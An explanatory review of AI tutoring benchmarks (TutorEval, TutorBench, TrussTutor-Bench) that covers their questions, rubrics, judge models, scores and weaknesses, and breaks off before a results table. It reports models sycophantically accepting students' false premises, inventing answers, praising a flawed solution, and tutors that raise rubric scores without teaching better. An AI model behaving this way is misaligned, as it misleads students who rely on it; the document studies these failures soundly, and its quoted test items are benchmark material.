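Seventeen researchers in science, engineering and mathematics, all with teaching experience, wrote the questions. Each received chapters on subjects they were qualified to teach, taken from LibreTexts, a website of open textbooks. Their only instruction was to write questions that students could plausibly ask. They wrote 834 questions about 202 chapters, at least three per chapter. The chapters average 1,800 words, and the longest has about 6,100. In the main version of the test, the model receives the whole chapter with the question and can write a reply of up to 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words.

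The questions vary widely because the writers had so much freedom. Princeton NLP's *LM Science Tutor*, the project's code repository, mentions requests to explain difficult passages, to go beyond the chapter and to check solutions to exercises. In one question about a chapter on the binomial theorem, the student asks for Exercise 1 to be worked out in as much detail as Example 2. The exercise is to calculate "8 choose 5", the number of ways to pick five things out of eight.

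The expert who wrote each question also listed its key points, drawing on their teaching experience. For the binomial exercise, one key point is the answer, 56. Another is to show the student how to cancel terms, which reduces the calculation to (8 × 7 × 6)/(3 × 2 × 1) and avoids multiplying out 8!.

The question about dehydration has four key points. The first is that the student is confused about how hydration relates to osmolarity, the amount of dissolved particles per unit volume. The other three explain the relationship in steps. Suppose 5 litres of blood contain 1,500 units of dissolved particles, or 300 per litre. If the body loses half a litre of water and the particles stay behind, the concentration rises to about 333 per litre. A reply that just repeated the textbook's statement that dehydration raises osmolarity would be true, but it wouldn't explain why, which is what the student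 asked.

### Four labels

Each question has four labels, which let researchers compare a model's scores on different kinds of question.

| Label | Meaning | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question makes sense without the chapter | 370 |
| Answer in chapter | The chapter contains the answer | 308 |
| Misleading | The wording could mislead, for example through a false assumption or an overconfident tone | 113 |
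| Difficulty | How hard the question is for the chapter's intended readers | 241 hard, 593 easy |

The first two labels are easy to confuse. The request about Exercise 1 makes no sense without the chapter, and the chapter contains the answer. The question about dehydration also refers to the chapter, but the chapter does not give the reason, so the model has to supply it. The answer is not in the chapter for 526 of the 834 questions (63%), so TutorEval tests scientific knowledge at least as much as reading.

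### From key points to a mark

GPT-4 Turbo grades the tutor's reply using the chapter, the question and the key points. According to the prompt, experts have confirmed that the key points are completely correct, and the model must check the reply against them. It writes a short justification and gives a mark from 0 to 3 for presentation, then does the same for correctness. Half marks are allowed.

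Presentation covers whether the reply is engaging and clearly organised, uses examples, and acknowledges what the student got right. For full marks on correctness, the reply must show an understanding of the question, make no false or misleading statements, include every essential step, leave out irrelevant material and relate the question properly to the chapter. Chevalier and colleagues convert the marks to percentages and usually report only correctness, which they consider more meaningful.

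One of their examples comes from a chapter on particle physics, which gives this equation for the invariant mass W of a group of particles:

W²c⁴ = (ΣE)² − (Σp)²c²

Here ΣE is the particles' total energy, Σp is their total momentum, and c is the speed of light. The student asks how the equation can be consistent with Einstein's E = mc², and adds that it looks wrong.

For a single particle of mass m and momentum p, the equation becomes m²c⁴ = E² − p²c². If the particle is at rest, p is zero and the equation reduces to E = mc². If it is moving, its energy is greater than mc². For example, a particle with mc² = 4 units and pc = 3 units has an energy of 5 units, because 4² + 3² = 5², but a student who used E = mc² would get 4 units.

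The same reasoning works for a group of particles. For an observer who measures their total momentum Σp as zero, the total energy is Wc², which is Einstein's formula with W in place of m.

The expert listed three key points. First, the student is mistaken in thinking that the equation is wrong. Second, Einstein's formula holds only at rest and follows from setting the momenta to zero. Third, the student is thinking of the chapter's second formula, which is for the case where the momenta cancel.

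The tested model replied that the equation is related to and consistent with E = mc². The judge agreed that the two are related, but gave the reply only 1.5 out of 3 for correctness because it did not explain that Einstein's formula holds only for an object at rest. The judge also gave it 1.5 for presentation.

If the test question had been whether the two equations were consistent, with "yes" as the stored answer, this reply would have received full marks. But a student who learns only that both equations are right still doesn't know which to use for a moving particle, and may well calculate 4 units instead of 5. TutorEval can use its key points to penalise such an omission, which a check for false statements would miss.

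A drawback is that the mark combines omissions with errors. Another reply could cover all three key points, add a false claim about momentum and also get 1.5. A student who read the first reply would need more information, while a student who read the second would need to be corrected. Yeadon and colleagues' count of false steps distinguishes these cases because it does not include missing proofs.

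The marks also depend on how well the expert chose the key points. One student asks whether the pictures used in a 2012 image-recognition contest are a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The two key points are the contest's full name and the size of its dataset, and neither answers the question. A judge that followed the list strictly would mark down a correct reply of "yes". The key point about Einstein's formula depends on a convention. Some older textbooks define mass so that it grows with speed, which makes E = mc² true for moving objects too. A tutor who used this definition to resolve the student's confusion would contradict a key point that the judge must treat as correct.

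The scoring rule would also give a low score to a tutor who holds back the answer. In response to the question about work, for example, a tutor might ask the student what would happen to the sledge if the rope pulled straight up. That response would cover neither of the question's key points.

### What models scored in 2024

Chevalier and colleagues tested models available in early 2024, and later added two versions of Llama 3. The table shows correctness scores for six of the models, all of which were given the chapter. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are OpenAI models, and the other four are open-weight.

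| Model | All questions | Easy | Hard | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.5% | 88.6% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 75.0% | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% | 73.1% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.7% | 71.3% | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% | 59.8% | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 33.2% | 38.1% | 21.3% | 23.4% |

GPT-4 averaged about 2.6 marks out of 3, or 87%. The judge was also a version of GPT-4, so it was in effect marking its own work, but human experts gave the same replies a higher score, about 92%. An average of 2.6 could mean that a model lost half a mark on most questions or that it failed about one question in seven completely. The second would be much worse for students, because a complete failure may leave them with a false belief, while a reply that loses half a mark may only be missing a detail.

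Weaker models tended to score higher for presentation than for correctness. The judge gave Vicuna 44.5% for presentation and 32.9% for correctness, a gap of almost 12 points, compared with about 4 points for GPT-4. The two marks measure different things, so a gap alone proves little, but Vicuna's larger gap suggests that students can't rely on a well-organised reply as a sign that the science is right.

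The researchers also asked the questions without the chapters. On the 464 questions that refer to the chapter, GPT-4's score fell from 83.4% to 67.2%, about half a mark per question. On the 370 closed-book questions, it barely changed, from 88.0% to 87.5%, which supports labelling them closed-book. The largest drop, from 89.6% to 63.0%, was on the 203 questions that both refer to the chapter and have their answer in it. Students who ask a chatbot about "the first equation" or "Exercise 1" will therefore often get a better reply if they paste in the text.

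GPT-4 still got 67% on questions about a text it was not given. Some of these questions, such as the one about dehydration, contain enough clues for a model to answer from general knowledge. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the chapters, because LibreTexts pages are common in collections of web text.

### Questions that assume something false

To answer an ordinary question, a model has to find the right information and explain it. For a false-premise question, it also has to identify the false claim and tell the student that it is untrue. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models often leave a false claim uncorrected when it is part of a routine request, even when they have the relevant knowledge. One test request was to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, although the model was actually released in 2023.

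In TutorEval, one student asks whether eutrophication, the build-up of nutrients in a lake or river, could lead to hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, because the algae grow explosively and consume the oxygen. Eutrophication does lead to hypoxia, but mainly because bacteria use up oxygen as they break down dead algae. A model that considered only the outcome might say yes and describe the harm to fish without correcting the student's mistake about the cause.

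The expert's first key point for this question is "This is false", but the question is labeled "not misleading". The 113 questions labeled misleading therefore do not include all of TutorEval's false-premise questions. Some of the 113 may not have a false premise, since a question can also be labeled misleading for its overconfident tone.

GPT-4 scored 75.9% on the misleading questions, and the published totals imply about 87% on the other 721. The same calculation gives gaps of 8 to 14 points for all six models in the table. False premises may not explain the whole gap, because misleading questions could also be harder in other ways. The published totals do not show how many questions are labeled both misleading and hard.

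A training experiment gives clearer evidence that misleading and non-misleading questions measure different abilities. Chevalier and colleagues trained copies of a small model on different sets of 10,000 artificial tutoring dialogues. In one set the simulated students were confident and knowledgeable, and in another they were unfocused and often wrong. The two models scored almost the same on questions that were not misleading, 47.2% and 48.0%. On misleading questions, the model trained with strong students scored 20.1% and the one trained with weak students scored 32.5%. The researchers suspect that some of the training data made models sycophantic. This is plausible, since a model trained mostly on dialogues with students who are right has little chance to learn how to correct one who is wrong.

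GPT-4 may have scored 75.9% by correcting nearly all of the false premises but explaining some incompletely, or by accepting some of them outright, so the score is not the share of premises it corrected. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) measures correction alone. A judge model receives the question, the false assumption, the correct information and the reply. It gives 1 if the reply challenges the assumption, even implicitly, and 0 if the reply accepts it. The reply about invariant mass would probably score 1 under this rule, because it did not accept that the textbook's equation was wrong. It received only half marks on TutorEval because it did not clear up the confusion behind the student's question.

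This difference may also explain an apparent contradiction in the TutorEval results. Chevalier and colleagues noticed that one of the small models they trained as a tutor would politely stand firm when a student implied that the textbook was wrong, but the same model scored only 29.4% on misleading questions. It may have been better at rejecting a false premise than at explaining what was true, although the researchers' informal impression may also have been too favourable.

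A benchmark also needs ordinary questions to catch models that object too often. If every question had a false premise, a model could do well by telling every student that they were mistaken. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tests a language model that runs on users' own devices with both kinds of question. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, such as questions about things that do not exist, but refused to answer only 0.7% of 150 ordinary ones. However, *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that adding a weak check of a question's assumptions makes answers to ordinary questions worse. TutorEval's other 721 questions provide some protection against needless objections, since a tutor that invented mistakes would lose marks on them.

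### Subjects and students

TutorEval covers some sciences much better than others.

| Subject | Questions | Misleading questions | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 362 | 55 | 83.4% |
| Computer science | 205 | 21 | 88.9% |
| Physics | 174 | 28 | 84.0% |
| Environmental science | 53 | 4 | 86.5% |
| Life sciences | 40 | 5 | 91.3% |

Chevalier and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics and computer science account for 567 of the 834 questions, or 68%. There are no chemistry questions, although LibreTexts has many chemistry chapters and the researchers used 119 chemistry textbooks to make their training dialogues. This gap more likely reflects the fields of the people who wrote the questions than a shortage of material.

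The imbalance has little effect on GPT-4's overall score, which would rise only from 85.5% to 86.8% if every subject counted equally. GPT-3.5's score would rise more, from 68.8% to 72.4%, because mathematics was its weakest subject. The small samples are a bigger problem. Each life-science question accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the life-science score, and five misleading questions are too few to show whether a model can correct common misconceptions about evolution, cells or genetics.

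The models also receive the chapters as text, so TutorEval cannot show whether they would notice that a student had misread a diagram. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests image-reading models on false-premise questions, divided into 13 types by the ability needed to spot the mistake. The models still had difficulty recognising false premises.

Another limitation is that experts wrote the questions by imagining what students would ask. An expert who makes up a confused question already knows what the confusion is, and can write the question so that a few key points resolve it. A real student may only be able to say that the page makes no sense, or may not realise they have misunderstood it. A tutor would then have to ask what the student had understood so far, which TutorEval can't test because it is single-turn.

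The test therefore ends before anyone can find out whether the explanation worked. After reading the reply about invariant mass, the student might ask, "So a moving particle has energy mc² too?" That question would reveal the misunderstanding, and a good tutor would try again. *ELBench* (2026), another education benchmark, criticizes single-turn tests in general on similar grounds, since a rubric applied once to a transcript can score the form of a teaching move but not its effect on a learner. Training models to score well on such a test may make the problem worse. Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor can improve on a measure it is trained on without its students learning any more.

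Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, go further and group TutorEval with evaluations that test only question answering and miss the intricacies of tutoring. This is a little harsh, since the key points often include a diagnosis of the student's confusion and the steps needed to resolve it. But they are right that answering questions is only part of a tutor's job. Several tasks in their benchmark give the model a student's incorrect solution to a maths problem and ask it, for example, to find the first mistake or write the teacher's next reply in a conversation. A separate model, trained to rate hints and guiding questions above giving away the answer, then compares the reply with a real teacher's.

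### Whether newer models have saturated it

TutorEval was not saturated in 2024. GPT-4 led Princeton NLP's leaderboard that November with 85.2%, followed by Llama 3 70B with 71.3%. On 834 questions, a 14-point gap clearly separates the two models. But human experts gave GPT-4 about 92%, which left little room for improvement, and Chevalier and colleagues were already planning to look into a harder benchmark.

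There seem to be no published TutorEval scores for models from 2025 or 2026. Macina and colleagues tested a small tutor model that Chevalier and colleagues had trained, but they used tasks from their own benchmark. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues write in *TutorBench* that leading models easily saturate recent tutoring benchmarks, but the nearly perfect scores they mention come from two tests other than TutorEval.

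The best current models have probably saturated TutorEval's ordinary questions. GPT-4 already scored 88.6% on the easy ones, and newer models know far more science, as their GPQA scores show. GPT-4 fell more than 20 points short of full marks on both the hard questions and the misleading ones, so these might still separate some models. But nobody knows the highest score a tutor could realistically achieve, because even an excellent reply may not get 3 out of 3 when the key points are incomplete or debatable.

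Chevalier and colleagues warn that scores from a different judge model, or from an updated GPT-4, would not be comparable with the originals. They released the original models' replies and marks so that a new judge can grade old and new replies together. The questions and key points have also been public since 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

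## TutorBench: rubrics for explanations, feedback and hints

TutorEval usually gives the model none of the student's own work. TutorBench is a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that produces training data for AI developers. Each of TutorBench's 1,490 examples does include something from the student, such as a follow-up question or a faulty solution. Of these examples, 828 include an image, such as a page of handwriting or a screenshot.

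Srinivasa and colleagues set the questions at the level of American high schools, including Advanced Placement courses, which teach first-year university material. The examples divide almost evenly among biology, physics, chemistry, statistics, calculus and computer science. Chemistry, which TutorEval leaves out, has 252 examples, and biology has 255. (A separate benchmark, in *DeepTutor* (2026), has the same name but builds its tasks around detailed profiles of individual learners.)

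Subject experts wrote the opening questions. According to Scale's blog post *TutorBench: Grading the Next Generation of AI Tutors* (Siegel and the Scale Research Team, 2025), a language model helped draft the later messages and experts edited them. The students are therefore invented, as in TutorEval. For each example, an expert also wrote an ideal reply and turned it into a list of rubric criteria. The benchmark has 15,220 criteria, with an average of about ten per example and a range of 3 to 39.

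### Three kinds of help

In 475 of the examples, the model receives a question, a tutor's explanation and the student's follow-up, and has to explain again. In one example, the student asks for the voltage of a cell made from silver and copper. The question gives each metal's standard reduction potential, a measure of how strongly its ions attract electrons, as +0.80 volts for silver and +0.34 volts for copper. After reading the solution, the student accepts the answer but asks why copper is reduced (gains electrons). The student also asks why "we don't multiply the silver reaction by 2" to match copper's two electrons.

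This follow-up combines a false premise with a good question. Silver has the higher potential, so silver ions gain electrons and copper metal loses them. The voltage is 0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46 volts. The student is right that two silver ions must react for each copper atom, because copper gives up two electrons and a silver ion takes only one. But the voltage does not double, because voltage is energy per unit of charge, and two silver ions involve twice the energy and twice the charge. A student who doubled silver's potential would get 1.60 − 0.34 = 1.26 volts. A model that only repeated the original solution would be correct but would not clear up either confusion.

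Another 508 examples ask the model to assess a student's solution. One is a multiple-choice question about the Calvin cycle, the stage of photosynthesis in which plants build sugar. The student has to pick the question most relevant to understanding the cycle:

- how chlorophyll captures light
- how plants use ATP, a molecule that carries energy, to form three-carbon carbohydrates
- how NADPH, another energy carrier, forms
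- how ATP forms

The student writes that the cycle uses ATP to make three-carbon compounds, which is the correct option almost word for word. The student also rejects the options about forming NADPH and ATP, because both happen in the light reactions, an earlier stage of photosynthesis. Then the student chooses chlorophyll, reasoning that it fuels the cycle. But chlorophyll captures light, which is also part of the light reactions, so the student's own reason for rejecting two options also rules out the chosen one. A reply that gave only the correct option would not point this out.

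In this task, when the example has no image, the student's solution appears in the conversation as if the model had written it, and the model is told to assess the "first response". A student pasting in homework would not present it that way, and a model might treat its own apparent work differently from someone else's.

The remaining 507 examples ask for a hint. The model sees an incomplete or mistaken solution and must guide the student to the next step without giving away the full answer. In one example, a student says Arctic foxes turn white in winter because the cold denatures the pigment in their fur, destroying the shape of its molecules. Denaturation usually results from heat or extreme acidity or alkalinity, not from cold. The foxes grow a new coat each season, and changing day length, acting through the hormone melatonin, controls how much pigment goes into the new hairs.

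Srinivasa and colleagues print all ten criteria in the rubric for this hint. Some address the misconception, for example by requiring the hint to prompt the student to ask whether denaturation could happen in freezing weather. Others require hints about day length, hormones and the new coat, and one forbids stating the final answer. GPT-5's hint met seven of the ten. It included questions about whether cold or heat denatures pigments, whether the fox keeps the same hairs all year, and whether temperature or day length is the more reliable signal of the season and could work through hormones. Because these are questions, GPT-5 did not technically reveal the answer, but a student who reads all of them has little left to work out.

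### How the criteria become a score

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. (It agreed with human experts about as often as they agreed with one another.) A critical criterion has a weight of 5 and a less important one a weight of 1. Some criteria describe a serious fault, such as revealing the answer when the student asked for a hint, and these have a weight of −5. The score for one reply is

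S = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

For a negative criterion, "met" means the reply has the fault. A model's overall score is the average of S over all examples.

Suppose a student has calculated 20 joules for the sledge and asks for a hint. An expert might write two criteria of weight 5: the reply identifies that the student used the whole force, and it prompts the student to find its forward part. Three criteria of weight 1 might cover an encouraging tone, a clear layout and praise for using the right distance. A criterion of weight −5 applies if the reply reveals the answer, 10 joules.

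The positive weights add up to 13. A reply that meets both major criteria and one minor one scores 11/13, or 85%. If it also reveals the answer, it scores 6/13, or 46%.

Revealing the answer therefore lowers the score by as much as missing one major criterion. A reply that meets all five positive criteria and then gives the answer away scores 8/13, or 62%. A tutor that asks only what would happen if the rope pulled straight up scores 5/13, or 38%, if the judge accepts this as prompting the student to find the forward part, although many teachers would prefer that hint. The penalty also shrinks as the rubric grows. With ten major criteria, giving the answer away would lower the score by 10 percentage points instead of 38.

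One of the published examples has a similar problem. A student has to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the hours that 30 classmates spend studying. The model's hint is a question about whether the student's sum for the mean includes the last two groups, followed by the formula for the variance. One criterion, with a weight of 5, requires an explanation that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units. That is the last step of the calculation, but the student seems to be stuck near the beginning. A hint that followed the instructions and guided the student only to the next step would lose those five points.

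The formula also doesn't penalise errors that the expert did not foresee. Suppose a reply to the sledge question met both major criteria but added the false rule that half of any slanted pull goes into lifting. It would lose no marks unless one of the criteria ruled out that mistake. TutorEval is stricter, since its judge must withhold full marks for any false statement. Srinivasa and colleagues labelled 2,480 of the TutorBench criteria as checks of truthfulness, compared with 7,620 for following instructions and 5,593 for suiting the student's level. The labels overlap, and a criterion about following instructions may also require a correct number, but a high score does not guarantee that everything in the reply is true.

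### Scores by task and skill

When Srinivasa and colleagues published the benchmark in autumn 2025, no model scored above 56%. The table shows five of the models, and its bottom row gives the average for the ten best.

| Model | Explaining again | Assessing a solution | Giving a hint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 66% | 50% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 58% | 56% | 55.3% |
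| o3 Pro | 53% | 58% | 53% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 46% | 48% | 58% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 43% | 46% | 59% | 49.7% |
| Average of the ten best | 47% | 52% | 54% | |

The overall ranking is a poor guide to which model gives the best hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall because it was far ahead at assessing solutions, but on hints it was level with the weakest of the ten models. Claude Opus 4 came seventh overall and gave the best hints. In an early version of the paper, the researchers attributed the Claude models' strength at hints to a focus on tutoring in their training, but they dropped that claim from the October version.

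Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is also too small to mean much, since it is only 0.3 points and each score has a margin of error of about one point. Gemini did better on criteria about tone, layout and noticing the student's emotions, while GPT-5 and o3 Pro did best on truthfulness and on matching the student's level. A student who cares most about getting the science right would have had a reason to choose GPT-5.

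A language model also sorted the criteria by the teaching skill they test. The ten best models met about 53% of the criteria for recognising a student's correct steps, and about the same share for incorrect steps. They met 42% of the criteria requiring an alternative solution and 33% of those requiring an example or analogy.

Srinivasa and colleagues kept the instructions brief to see what models do without elaborate prompting. For explanations, the model is told only to answer clearly and adjust to what the student finds confusing. A model that gives a clear explanation with no analogy has followed those instructions and still fails the criterion, so the low figure for examples does not mean that models can't think of any. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on test items that mainly require recalling facts than on those that require evaluation, and the researchers suggest that models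 may fail to state what they know unless asked. Students can partly make up for this by requesting an example, but those who don't know what would help them are unlikely to ask.

Most models scored slightly lower on examples with images than on text-only ones. GPT-5 scored 54.0% with images and 57.0% without, and GPT-4o scored 33.7% and 39.1%. But half of the text-only examples ask for a second explanation, the hardest task on average, compared with 18% of those with images. Reading the student's handwriting may therefore lower scores by more than these differences.

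Two of the open-weight models that Schroeder and colleagues tested on school science were also tested on TutorBench's text-only examples. OSS 120b scored 56.0%, almost as high as GPT-5's score, and OSS 20b scored 49.0%. Both had scored between 94% and 98% on the school science questions. The way the TutorBench examples were chosen makes this comparison unfair, so the lower scores don't show that the models know the science but cannot teach it.

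### How much of the low score is built in

After writing the examples, the researchers gave them to five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They kept an example only if at least three of the five scored below 50% on it. They state that they did this to make the benchmark difficult, but it also affects what the scores mean.

If a model scores 75% on half of the candidate examples and 45% on the other half, its average is 60%. If the testers discard the easier half, the average falls to 45%, although the model tutors as well as before. Srinivasa and colleagues do not say how many examples they discarded or what the models scored on the full set, so readers cannot work out how large this effect was.

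The rule limits the average score of the five models used for filtering. At least three of them scored below 50% on every example that was kept, so the average for all five would have been below 70% even if the other two had been perfect. This limit applies only to the replies used for filtering, and a single model could in principle do much better than the group. But an overall score near 50% is little evidence of how well these models would handle a typical request from a student.

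Scale AI nevertheless concludes on the benchmark's website that current models "fall short of being effective tutors". The absolute scores are weak evidence for this, partly because of the filter and partly because the researchers report no score for human tutors. Each rubric is based on one expert's ideal reply, so another good teacher who chose a different analogy or left out the alternative solution would also miss some of the criteria.

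A filter like this may also favour examples with faulty rubrics, because most models will fail an unreasonable criterion, making the example more likely to be kept. The judges' veto in the school science benchmark had the opposite weakness, since it tended to remove sound but difficult questions.

The filter pulled the scores on all three tasks down towards 50% or below, so the seven-point gap between explanations and hints is weak evidence of which is harder for models in general. Comparisons between skills are somewhat more reliable, because criteria about spotting mistakes and criteria about giving analogies often apply to the same reply.

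*TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark about students with learning and behavioural difficulties, shows how much a score depends on the marking rule. Its best model scored 55.8%, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on TutorBench, but the TutorCaseBench figure is the share of replies that satisfy a rubric criterion, while the TutorBench figure is an average of weighted marks.

### The latest leaderboard

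By late November 2026, Scale AI's public leaderboard had 27 entries. These are ten of them.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muse Spark | Meta | 68.6% |
| 2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 56.6% |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 55.7% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 55.3% |
| 6 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 54.6% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | Anthropic | 53.7% |
| 11 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 53.5% |
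| 12 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.0% |
| 26 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 40.2% |
| 27 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 36.1% |

Apart from Muse Spark, the newer models have made almost no progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Vals AI's table on GPQA Diamond, is nearly three points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro here, and GPT-5.2 is about two points behind GPT-5. The filter for difficult examples does not explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five models used to select them, which should have put it at a disadvantage against later models.

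One possible explanation is that newer models cover fewer criteria because their replies are shorter or focus on a single difficulty. Another is that developers have put more effort into models' ability to solve problems than into their ability to explain them. The leaderboard gives only overall scores, with no replies, lengths or results by task, which is not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

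The leaderboard omits the strongest current models. In July, Fortune (2026) named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as Anthropic's flagship models and GPT-5.6 as OpenAI's, and none of them appears. Later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and Meta's Muse Wonder are also missing. The entry for Muse Spark has no version number, but it is probably the original model, which Meta released in April. Vals AI's *Muse Spark 1.2* lists a newer version from August. Students therefore cannot use the leaderboard to choose among today's best models, or to learn whether Muse Spark would still be ahead of them.

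Scale AI also has close ties to the developer of the leading model. According to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a news item from 1 December, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and is one of its customers. Alexandr Wang, who co-founded Scale and used to run it, is its chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. He also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) names as the model's developer.

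Scale has said that it operates independently. *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, June 2025) stated that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential information, that Wang would have no role in day-to-day management, and that directors must recuse themselves from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest.

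There is no evidence that Meta saw the test examples in advance or that Scale marked Muse Spark generously, and Meta did not mention tutoring when it announced the model. But the companies' relationship could still matter indirectly, through training data. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that when the deal was completed, a Meta spokesperson said the companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models". If some of that data resembled TutorBench, with expert rubrics for explanations and hints, Muse Spark could have learned to write replies that earn marks without seeing the questions.

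Muse Spark may also be a better tutor. Its 12-point lead is far larger than the margin of error of about one point, and Meta's previous entry, Llama 4 Maverick, scored only 40.2%. A group with no stake in either company could find out by testing Muse Spark and its rivals on new examples and publishing the replies. Until then, the score is best treated as a promising result from an interested party.

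### A tutor that asks a question and waits

In July 2025, OpenAI added study mode, a setting designed for learning, to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, study mode works through problems with students in conversation, following instructions that the company wrote with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy. Srinivasa and colleagues found that study mode scored 46.9% on TutorBench, lower than the 55.3% that GPT-5 scored without it.

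The researchers are cautious about this result and left study mode out of their main ranking. Study mode was available only through the ChatGPT website, so they could not give it the same background instructions as the other models. Instead, they put a short request in the student's message.

The researchers offer two explanations for study mode's lower score. First, study mode often gave a partial reply and ended by asking the student a question, such as whether to go through the next step together. They write that these incomplete answers "naturally score lower" and acknowledge that TutorBench is unsuitable for them. Second, study mode's complete replies also scored lower than GPT-5's because they were more concise and met fewer criteria. The researchers do not say how much of the roughly eight-point gap comes from each cause.

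Some of study mode's low marks were clearly deserved. One student had to use a formula to predict an elk's weight from its chest size, then calculate the residual, which is the actual weight minus the predicted one. The student rounded 546.47 to 545.0 partway through. This is an error of only 0.3%, but the last step subtracts two numbers that are close together, so the student got about 10 kilograms instead of 8.13. Study mode called the solution "solid and accurate" and met two of the eight criteria. GPT-5 found the error, gave the correct figure and met seven.

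Study mode's hint about the Arctic fox was also poor. It told the student to think about how temperature affects pigment production, and said the contrast between warm and cold months would help explain the colour change. This encourages the student to keep looking for the answer in temperature, when the rubric points to day length. The hint met one of ten criteria, the one that forbids stating the final answer, which an empty reply would also have met.

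In another example, study mode lost marks mainly for waiting. A student has to find the dimensions that give a prism of fixed volume the smallest surface area. The base of the prism has sides of a, a + 6, 5 and 5 inches. To find its perimeter, the student wrote 2a + 2(a + 6) + 2(5), which counts the sides a and a + 6 twice, and then simplified this to 4a + 16 instead of 4a + 22. The correct perimeter is 2a + 16.

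Study mode explained that the surface area includes two bases but only one perimeter, pointed out the doubled sides, and asked the student to add up the four lengths once. It said it would continue from there. GPT-5 corrected both mistakes and then solved the whole problem, including the calculus, to get the answer, about 4.91 inches.

GPT-5 met six of the eight criteria and study mode met one, for acknowledging that the student was confused. Study mode lost some of the marks because it overlooked the mistake in the algebra. But the rubric also requires the correct final answer and the full equation for the surface area, and a tutor who stops to let the student work cannot give those in the same message. If the student had replied with 2a + 16, study mode could have moved on to the surface area and perhaps left the student to do the calculus, but TutorBench marks only one reply.

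## TrussTutor-Bench: what a model does when a student doubts correct work

The students in these three examples made mistakes. Other students get the work right but don't trust it, perhaps because a friend got a different answer. A tutor then has to check the work and tell the student it is correct.

TrussTutor-Bench, which Apostolakis and colleagues published in October 2026, tests how thirteen models respond when a student doubts correct work, and how well they solve problems and find mistakes. Its 200 problems are about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars joined at their ends that hold up many roofs and bridges. A bar is in tension if the forces at its ends stretch it, and in compression if they squeeze it.

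### A triangle of three bars

One problem has a truss shaped like an equilateral triangle, resting on supports at its bottom corners, A and B. A load of 50 kilonewtons (kN) pushes down on the top corner, C, and the task is to find the largest compression in any bar. By symmetry, each support pushes up with 25 kN, so the sloping bar at corner A has to push down with 25 kN. This bar is at 60 degrees to the ground, so the compression along it is 25/sin 60°, or 28.87 kN, which is the answer. The bar also pushes corner A outwards with 14.43 kN, so the bottom bar has to pull the corner back and is in tension.

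Apostolakis and colleagues solve every problem with two programs. One balances the forces algebraically and records each step. The other treats the bars as springs, calculates how far the joints move, and works out the forces from those movements. A problem enters the benchmark only if the two sets of forces agree almost exactly and a person has compared the result with the textbook or the intended answer. Of the 200 problems, 98 come from six textbooks, and the researchers wrote the other 102.

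The student's work also comes from a program, which rewrites the recorded steps of the verified solution as numbered steps with diagrams. To add a mistake, the program replaces one operation with a faulty version and carries the error through the later steps. It records which step it changed, so nobody has to search the solution for the error.

There are two kinds of mistake, one early in the solution and one late. The early one is a sign error in the turning effect of the loads, which makes the support forces wrong. In the triangle, support A then pushes up with 75 kN, support B pulls down with 25 kN, and the force in the sloping bar at A triples to 86.60 kN. The forces at corner B no longer balance, but the program continues the calculation anyway, as a student who doesn't check the work would. The late mistake is in problems where the student imagines cutting the truss in two and balances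 the forces on one part. The sizes of the forces are right, but tension and compression are swapped. An engineer who made this mistake might use a cable where the structure needs a stiff strut.

Each model goes through four runs.

| Run | Student's work | Student's question | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | None | None | 200 |
| Doubted work | Correct | Where is my mistake? | 200 |
| Early error | Sign error in the support forces | Is my work correct? | 163 |
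| Late error | Tension and compression swapped | Is my work correct? | 52 |

The last two runs are smaller because some solutions do not contain the operation that the program corrupts.

In the doubted-work run, the student claims to know the answer is wrong because friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all have a different one. The student has already checked the work three times and adds, "Please don't just tell me my work looks right". Some TutorEval questions also rest on a false premise, but here the student presses the model much harder to accept it.

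The model must return a verdict on the work, the number of the first wrong step (if any) and a short explanation for the student. A program checks the verdict and step number, and both must be right. In the solving run, every quantity the problem asks for must be right, with a margin of 1% for numbers.

### Solving a problem and standing by the answer

The table shows eleven of the thirteen models, in order of solution accuracy. GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax-M3 are open-weight models.

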